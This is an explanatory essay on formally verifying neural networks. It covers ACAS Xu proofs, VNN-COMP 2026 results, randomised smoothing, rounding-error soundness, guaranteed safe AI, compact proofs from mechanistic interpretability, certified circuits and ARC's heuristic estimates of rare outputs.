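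One of those problems is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the only way to violate this clause is a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The unit relu(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network can add up one such unit per clause, and the sum is zero exactly when every clause is satisfied. To exclude fractional inputs, the network also adds up relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Deciding whether both sums can be zero at once is therefore the same as deciding whether all the clauses can be satisfied.

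NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real problems are easier. The annual competition VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four verifiers got all 100 right (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally stored its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 relu units and five inputs: the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice, determine which network to use.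 The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system selects the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties as inequalities and looked for inputs that would violate them. Their results included these:

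| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
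| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was wrong, and the first specification of even this simple system contained an error.

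Each relu unit can be active or inactive, so trying every combination for 300 units would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting some relu equations fail temporarily while it adjusts the values. It splits a unit into separate active and inactive cases only after repairing that unit five times. Often, after it had split about 10% of the units, the others didn't need splitting.

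Verifiers have become much faster since then. In 2026, three of them settled all 186 combinations of property and network in the competition, within a limit of 116 seconds each. Many of the proofs took about two seconds, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network on the first property in the table. But these proofs don't extend to other properties of the same networks. The verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 properties in a new set that required the outputs to be monotonic.

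ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well. The networks are small, and their five inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, so an engineer can express "directly ahead" as a range of angles. The old table shows what the advice should be. But the proofs assume that the sensors report the intruder's position correctly. They also don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

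### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 ranked 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in its main track. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in the previous year's competition, described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%. Its results varied widely between sets of problems:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled or wrong |
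|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16, the largest network in both years, was easier to verify than transformers about 2,000 times smaller, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If the permitted changes to an image are small, most relu units keep the same sign throughout the input set, and the verifier never has to split on them. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than relu, such as multiplying two varying quantities. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and about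 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A lower-placed verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This might be a breakthrough, but the problems would seldom expose a false proof because their proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large to verify by splitting, researchers can instead certify a smoothed version of the classifier. Given a classifier f and an image x, the smoothed classifier g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label.

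If f labels the noisy copies with the most common class with probability p_A and with the runner-up with probability p_B, then g gives the same label to every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

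The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the noisy copies that f labels differently lie beyond a flat boundary. If they make up 1% of the copies, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the image. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that distance is 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16. Moving the image that far towards the boundary puts half of the noisy copies beyond it, and moving it any further would change the majority label.

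The method needs only the outputs of f, so it works for any architecture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits it with the first certificates for ImageNet classifiers, which other methods could not handle.

A radius of 1.16 is small, however. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the certified radius. The certificate does cover a change of about 0.02 in every value of a small CIFAR-10 image, which a person would hardly notice.

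Larger radii quickly require many more noisy copies because p_A has to be estimated from them. A radius of 2 with the same noise requires p_A to be above 0.99997. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 95,000 noisy copies, all given the same label. More noise would increase the radius but make the image harder to classify. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the share of test images with a correct, certified label falls gradually as the required radius grows and then drops to zero. The guarantee applies only to g, so anyone relying on it has to run f many times for every prediction.

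### Computing cost

Some researchers train networks specifically to be easy to verify, but even these can take a long time. For one set of competition problems, the proposer trained image classifiers in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label:

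| Network | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Nobody can tell whether the wide or the standard CIFAR-10 network is more robust without more computing. The wide network looks less robust, but if every unsettled case turned out to be safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Across all six networks in the study, the cases that timed out took about 35 days of computing time.

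How hard a network is to verify can also depend on how it is written. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. The two leading verifiers still solved all 120 of its competition problems, while some others struggled.

### Loose bounds

Bounds get looser as they pass through a network. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers a and b with a + b and a − b. After two layers the first number is (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a, so its true range has doubled. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and computes a range four times as wide as the original. After 20 such layers, the computed range is 1,024 times too wide.

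Splitting compensates for loose bounds but creates more cases to check. SuperSimple, one of the competition verifiers, computes linear bounds but deliberately never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties of ACAS Xu, while verifiers that also split proved all 139.

Developers can also train the network so that simple bounds stay tight, but this lowers its accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the table is 83.5% accurate, while the ordinary network for which researchers derived a 12.4% statistical bound is 95.7% accurate. An approver might have to choose between the more accurate network and the one with proofs.

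### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In double-precision arithmetic, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right can give 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs more digits than the format can store. Reordering the calculation as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the first calculation to show why the order of operations matters when verifying deployed networks.

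The network in use may therefore compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for and found inputs where this difference violated properties a complete verifier had "proved". According to *TAO* (2025), the order of additions can also vary with the hardware and scheduling, so the same network may give different outputs for the same input.

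A verifier can allow for rounding by adding a safety margin to its bounds, as Jia and Rinard recommend, although this loosens them. Another approach is to verify the network's actual code, including its arithmetic. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues consider this necessary for safety-critical systems.

Verifiers are also large programs, and they have bugs. Zhou et al. (2025), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, and used them to expose false proofs by leading verifiers. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had one answer marked incorrect, on a problem of this kind. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers usually detect a false proof only when another verifier finds a counterexample,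 so some may go unnoticed. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Writing the specification

Faster computers and better algorithms could reduce all of these problems, but a proof would still need a specification. To prove that a car's camera system detects every pedestrian, someone would have to define which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. If anyone could write that definition as a formula, there would be little need to train a network on examples.

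Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a correctly labelled photograph x and a small number ε, and prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. A person has already identified the pedestrian in x, so the proof doesn't require a general definition of a pedestrian. But the proof covers only images within ε of x, so each new photograph needs its own proof, and certified accuracy is still a statistical estimate over a sample from P.

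Photographs from a new city fall far outside those neighbourhoods. The competition's traffic sign classifiers were trained on German signs, and one of them scored 96.5% on German test images. On the sign types that the countries share, it scored 88.2% in Belgium and 81.5% in China. Even if a verifier had proved local robustness for every German test image, the proofs would not have covered the Chinese signs.

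Another option is to describe changes that could happen in the world. In MetaRoom, a set of competition problems, a camera moves or turns in a room. Verifiers settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

For larger changes, researchers can place an image generator in front of the network and verify the two together. In a benchmark for taxiing aircraft, the generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the scene, and produces the camera image. This replaces thousands of pixel inputs with four, and the property becomes a statement about where the aircraft is and how it steers. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a wet taxiway if the generator never produces one.

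Verifying networks that process language raises a similar problem. A competition benchmark for chatbot filters represents each sentence as 30 numbers and draws a box around the numbers for several rewordings of it. The filter should give every point in the box the same label. But some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and the box may miss rewordings that nobody thought of. The leading verifiers found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but these may not correspond to sentences that a user could type.

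Useful specifications are easier to write when the inputs are measurements. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. The specified properties require, for example, that the estimate stay within an expected range when certain readings do. Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems. Proofs like these could support the tests that EASA requires, but evidence is still needed that the specified properties are the ones that matter.

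### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for using proofs. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be weaker than an absolute proof, and it can use several world models, each with its own probability.

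Suppose a controller steers a taxiing aircraft. In the world model, the controller halves the aircraft's distance from the centre line every second, and then the wind pushes the aircraft sideways by up to 1 metre. The specification requires the aircraft to stay within 5 metres of the line. The verifier can prove that an aircraft starting within 2 metres of the line meets this specification. If the aircraft is within 2 metres, the controller brings it within 1 metre and the wind adds at most 1 metre, so it is still within 2 metres a second later, and the same holds for every second after that.

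If the real wind can push the aircraft by 3 metres a second, the proof is still valid but the aircraft may not be safe. Starting 2 metres from the line, it could be 4 metres away after one second, 5 after two and 5.5 after three. The most obvious objection to the proposal is that any error in the world model can undermine the guarantee.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for this by asking that the world model overestimate possible effects where feasible. In the example, the argument works for any push of up to 2.5 metres a second, so the designer could assume 2.5 instead of 1. But too large an overestimate can rule out a controller that would be safe in use. If the designer assumed pushes of 3 metres a second, the proof would fail for this controller, even at an airport where the wind never gets that strong. The world model also doesn't have to describe everything, only what matters for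 the specification.

Simple equations can't describe a busy street or a hospital, so the world model would probably have to be learned, which brings back the original difficulty of certifying a learned model on unfamiliar inputs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety. Errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions, and they may persist when the model is updated. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning world models in a form that verifiers can analyse, measuring their error, and correcting them when their predictions are wrong. That would detect some errors, but possibly only after an unsafe action.

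The specification is also harder to write for a general-purpose system. "Stay within 5 metres of the line" is precise, but "do not harm anyone" would require definitions of harm and causation that hold in situations nobody has considered. A defender of the proposal can restrict it to tasks with clear limits, such as running a power grid, and accept that it doesn't cover an assistant that answers any question.

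Verifiers also can't handle the largest networks. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, compared with many billions in a large language model, and the proofs about it concern small changes to individual images. The physicist Max Tegmark's answer, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, is that people could have a powerful network write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification, then deploy the program instead of the network. This could work well for a flight controller. It is less promising for finding pedestrians in an image, because nobody knows how to write either the specification or an ordinary program that does the job as well as a network.

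So far, guarantees for complete systems exist mainly for small control problems. In one competition benchmark on the stability of a simulated drone, the leading verifiers proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. The equations of the drone's motion were too awkward for the benchmark, so its designers replaced them with a small network trained to approximate them, and the proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that this network describes its motion accurately.

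### Proofs written by AI

During 2026, AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics and wrote many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check. This matters for verification because formal proofs used to take experts a great deal of work. A small, well-tested checker can confirm a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it.

AI can also write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. This is an excellent score, but it doesn't prove that Vibecheck is sound. If verifiers produced proofs that a separate program could check, their bugs would matter much less.

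Tegmark's plan benefits most directly. He reported in the talk that AI systems produced verified programs in 27% of attempts in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and he expected these rates to improve soon.

Complexity theorists generally expect that some true properties of networks have no short proof, however skilled the prover. For a particular network, an AI system might still find a proof much shorter than a case-by-case one, perhaps by using knowledge of how the network works.

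It also doesn't settle whether the theorem is the right one to prove. A proof checker would accept the argument about the taxiing aircraft with an assumed wind limit of 1 metre a second, but someone would still have to measure the wind to see whether that limit holds. AI systems could help by suggesting missing conditions or by searching for situations in which a specification permits something dangerous. But for the car's camera system, they would need some other way to decide what counts as a pedestrian. A learned classifier used for this would itself need a certificate.

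## Using explanations to shorten proofs

General-purpose verifiers don't use an explanation of how a network works, and they may have to check an enormous number of cases. Someone who understands the mechanism may be able to shorten the proof by showing that most of the cases make no difference. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tries this on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers.

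### Finding the largest number

Each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each with one layer, one attention head and no ReLU units. Across all possible lists, their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of its position or the last number in the list. In the list 12, 50, 47, 10, the 50 gets about 41 times the weight of the 47 and about 98% of the total, so the model outputs 50.

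The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, without using this mechanism. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Adding a fifth number to each list would multiply the number of operations by about 80.

A shorter proof uses the way the model combines the numbers. For the list 50, 20, 30, 10, a wrong answer scores higher than "50" only if a certain sum, with one term for each number in the list, is positive. The order of the numbers has a small effect, which the proof covers by assuming the least favourable order. Apart from that effect, the sum for this list is exactly halfway between the sums for 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10, so if the model gets both of those lists right, it must also get the original right.

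The proof therefore only needs to check lists made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This cubic proof needs about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy. The bound is lower because one failure on a simplified list removes the guarantee for every list that depends on it, even if the model gets most of those right.

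Even shorter proofs rely on more of the mechanism. A number 10 below the largest gets less than 1/200,000 of the largest number's attention weight, so its exact value hardly matters. The proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume the worst effect any of them could have.

Combining such worst cases carelessly wastes much of the bound. Suppose one part of a score is −10 in situation A and +10 in situation B, while another part is about +10 in A and −10 in B, give or take 0.1. Adding the separate minimums gives −20.1, although the total never falls below −0.1. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of the second part in each situation into the first part before taking minimums. The results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

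| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Small numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Small numbers grouped, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Attention also reduced to one pattern | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. For brute force, this is the size of a table with 64 output scores for every input list. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally used more understanding of the model and gave looser bounds.

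How loose the bounds are depends partly on how well the explanation fits the model. If attention depended only on the number being looked at, every row in a 64 × 64 table of attention scores would be the same. The real tables come close, with one pattern about 620 times as strong as the next. Among proofs that replaced the table with this pattern, models that fitted it better tended to get higher bounds for the same amount of computation. Even where this relationship was clearest, fit accounted for only 41% of the variation between models.

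### What the bound is worth

A mistaken explanation can't make one of these proofs false. Gross and colleagues prove that their calculation gives a valid lower bound on the accuracy of any model with this design, whatever its weights. The explanation only affects whether that bound is high enough to be useful. After retraining a model, a developer could rerun the calculation and get a valid bound without first checking that the new model works in the same way.

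An approver who only needs to know average accuracy would again do better with an ordinary test. A score of 99.92% on 10,000 random lists would put the true accuracy above 99.8% with 95% confidence. But the cubic proof also identifies particular lists on which the model is certainly right. If a new source Q produces only those lists, then L(f, Q) is zero, however much Q differs from the training distribution.

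The mechanism also suggests that the model might fail on lists of small numbers, because copying works reliably only for numbers above about 6. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible lists contain no number above 6, so getting all of them wrong would barely change the model's average accuracy. But a user whose numbers never went above 6 might get mostly wrong answers.

### Small errors that add up

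Gross and colleagues name "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Simplifying the finished product introduces only a small error, but multiplying out the matrices is part of the computation they want to avoid. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

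Suppose we add 100 leftover terms, each of size 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for a total of 1, which is 10 times as much. If this happens at each of four steps and the allowances multiply, the final allowance is 10,000 times too large.

A better explanation might show why the errors cancel. But Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short, understandable reason, in which case more interpretability research would not remove the problem.

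### Adding on a clock

The networks in that study had no relu units, which most networks use. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder case of networks with relu units, using transformers trained to add on a 59-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues had found the rotation method that such networks use, but had not explained how the relu layer contributes to it.

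Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each of its units. For numbers a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, the exact area is

∫ relu(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The area is largest when c is the right answer. Each unit has its own angle φ, which determines where its rectangle stands, and its weights determine the rectangle's width.

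This account leads to a bound that covers every input without running the model on any of them. The curve that remains after removing a part that is easy to describe exactly never has a slope steeper than 2. A rectangle of width w centred on its unit's angle therefore differs from the true area by at most w²/2, and a similar formula covers rectangles that are off centre. The calculation adds up these maximum errors, so the amount of computation depends on the number of units, not the number of possible inputs.

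For the main network, the proved bounds on the error were between 48% and 70% of the typical size of the area, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Any bound below 100% is non-vacuous, but these were far above the actual errors, partly because errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel and Yip and colleagues had no way to account for this with little computation. The bounds apply to the relu layer's output, not to the accuracy of the whole network. In 100 of 151 networks, every unit used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the account predicts.

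Trying to complete the explanation also exposed a gap in it, because the network's scores fitted an older formula better than the one its known algorithm implied. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker signals at twice the main frequencies, which help when the main calculation barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

### Grading explanations with proofs

Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to networks trained on a family of tasks that includes clock addition. Its new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures accuracy and simplicity together. Simplicity matters because a brute-force proof gives a perfect bound without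 explaining anything.

Researchers have written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the key bottleneck for larger models. The paper studies features shared across a network's layers, which should suit compact proofs better than features found separately in each layer, but it leaves constructing such a proof to future work. AI systems could do much of the proof-writing, but they would still need to find a short reason why the leftover errors cancel, which may not exist.

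Other researchers prove narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check, for example, whether part of a small network always makes the same decision as a short symbolic program. Attempts to find such parts in trained networks failed, so the paper turns to building networks that a solver can check. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend observations about attention from one input to a neighbourhood around it. They might prove that the tokens that receive the most attention stay the same under every one of a specified set of small changes to the input.

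*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) replaces blocks of real language models, the largest being Llama-3.2-3B with about three billion parameters, with structured substitutes. It certifies a bound on how far each substitute departs from the original block on relevant inputs. A theorem checked in Lean then combines these bounds into one for the whole model, using the greatest factor by which each block can enlarge a difference in its input. These factors multiply, so the combined bound can become very loose in a deep model. A substitute can also match a block closely without being understandable, so the method certifies an approximation more than an explanation.

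### Certified Circuits

An approver who relies on an explanation may want a guarantee about the explanation itself. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, which is the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. To find a circuit for recognising crocodiles, they might collect crocodile photographs, score each channel in the network by its contribution and keep the highest-scoring channels. Replacing a few of the photographs can produce a noticeably different circuit.

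Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, adapt randomised smoothing to this problem by varying the dataset instead of the pixels:

1. Delete each photograph with a probability of 60%, and run the usual circuit-finding method on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Include a channel if it is reliably in more than 95% of the resulting circuits, exclude it if it is reliably absent from more than 95%, and otherwise abstain.

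Suppose someone changes r photographs by adding, removing or replacing them. A random selection is unaffected if it happens to omit all the changed photographs, which has probability pʳ when the deletion rate is p. The share of circuits containing a given channel can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above a threshold τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. The largest whole number r that satisfies this is the certified radius:

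r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

The standard setting for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, gives a radius of 1, so it covers a change to a single photograph. A radius of 5 would require deleting about 89% of the photographs each time. Anani and colleagues reached a radius of 59 with larger datasets, which requires a deletion rate of about 99%.

The formula guarantees that an included channel will still appear in most of the circuits. This is slightly weaker than the stated guarantee, which is that the circuit stays unchanged, with 99.9% confidence. Suppose a channel enters the circuit whenever the selection contains at least one photograph with a bird. With six such photographs, the channel appears in 95.3% of the circuits and is included. Removing one of them lowers the share to 92.2%, so the method abstains and the channel drops out.

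The certificate doesn't establish that the circuit is faithful, because a method that ignored the photographs and always returned the same channels would be perfectly stable. Stability also doesn't rule out a shortcut. For the class "digital watch", the channels on which the method abstained mostly responded to things like hands and wrists, so the method can remove a cue that varies between photographs. But if every cow in the dataset stands on grass, a channel that detects grass could appear in every circuit.

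The experimental results go beyond what the theorem guarantees. Anani and colleagues switched off everything outside a circuit and tested the circuit on photographs of its own class. On ImageNet, certified circuits were right 95% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the figures were 94%, 60% and 7%.

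These scores show that a circuit is sufficient to produce the answer, but not that it would reject photographs of other things, such as a log. They therefore do not mean that the circuits are better classifiers. A network that answered "crocodile" to every photograph would score 100% on crocodiles, and switching off channels that support other classes pushes a network in that direction.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies circuits against a different kind of change. According to Anani and colleagues, it proves that a fixed circuit remains faithful when its inputs change slightly, but its exact verifiers limit it to small models and datasets. They ran their own method on GPT-2 Small and standard image networks, but have not yet tested it on larger language models.

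### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that compounding errors might be manageable if researchers accepted an estimate of the typical case instead of a guarantee for the worst one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is developing this idea through heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a computation by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. For the 100 leftover terms, a heuristic argument would predict a total with a magnitude of about 0.1.

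Explanations could be most useful for estimating the probability of rare outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions share a hidden cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate that assumes independence.

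ARC doesn't expect a person to understand the explanations behind these estimates. An explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and might be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. An approver would therefore have to trust the algorithm that turns the explanation into an estimate.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed example. Its method estimates the average output of a relu network with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running the network. For instance, if the input to a relu unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), about 0.40. The method computes such statistics for each layer from those of the previous layer.

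Knowing each unit's average isn't enough to work out how much a network's output varies. The small network from the discussion of verifiers computes relu(z) twice and subtracts one copy from the other. Treating the two units as independent gives the output a standard deviation of 0.83, but including their covariance gives the correct value, zero. Wu and colleagues also track higher-order statistics, called cumulants, which describe relationships among several units and departures from a bell curve.

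In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling using the same compute. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that, at any fixed depth, their method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough, but the proof covers polynomial units and not ReLU.

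They also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. With the compute needed to draw 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695, while their method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about one in 570,000. This matters for distribution shift because an event too rare to appear in any test might be common under Q. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimate, making the event less likely without observing it.

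### How such estimates can fail

New facts can overturn a heuristic estimate, but not a conclusion proved from true assumptions. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that a heuristic estimator "could have terrible performance", but argues that whenever an estimate fails, some further structure explains why, and taking that structure into account would correct the estimate. This is little help to an approver who has to decide before anyone has found the structure.

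ARC's rules increase the danger in some cases. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and then 100 random inputs all produce 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. An estimator of the kind ARC wants would hardly change its answer without an explanation of why the output is always 1, because the rules forbid assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. This protects against a model that behaves well only on the inputs people try, but it also means the estimate leaves out strong evidence when the explanation is missing.

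These estimates also have no equivalent of a confidence level. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* tried to define when an estimator's errors are unpredictable from the arguments it has received. It rejected its proposed definition after running into barriers even in simple problems, and left the question open. Without such a definition, an approver can't issue a certificate stating how likely an estimate of one in a billion is to be wrong.

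The finished weights may also hide the relevant structure. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, which an approver who receives only the finished model could not do.

### From random networks to large models

Wu and colleagues' method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. When they used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the weights were no longer random. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. ARC has since launched a contest with at least $100,000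 in prizes for better estimates (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*), but it also concerns random networks.

For a large model such as a chatbot, the distribution of inputs is unknown, so researchers would have to estimate it from examples while still analysing the model's behaviour from its structure. ARC has spent little time on this problem. Its researchers also say they don't fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure in a computation and using it to correct an estimate.

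In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), ARC's executive director considers GPT-5.6's performance on randomly generated mathematics problems. Researchers can measure how often the model solves them, but cannot predict this rate by analysing how it works. The director thinks good explanations of such behaviour very likely exist, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the model. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director sees a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.
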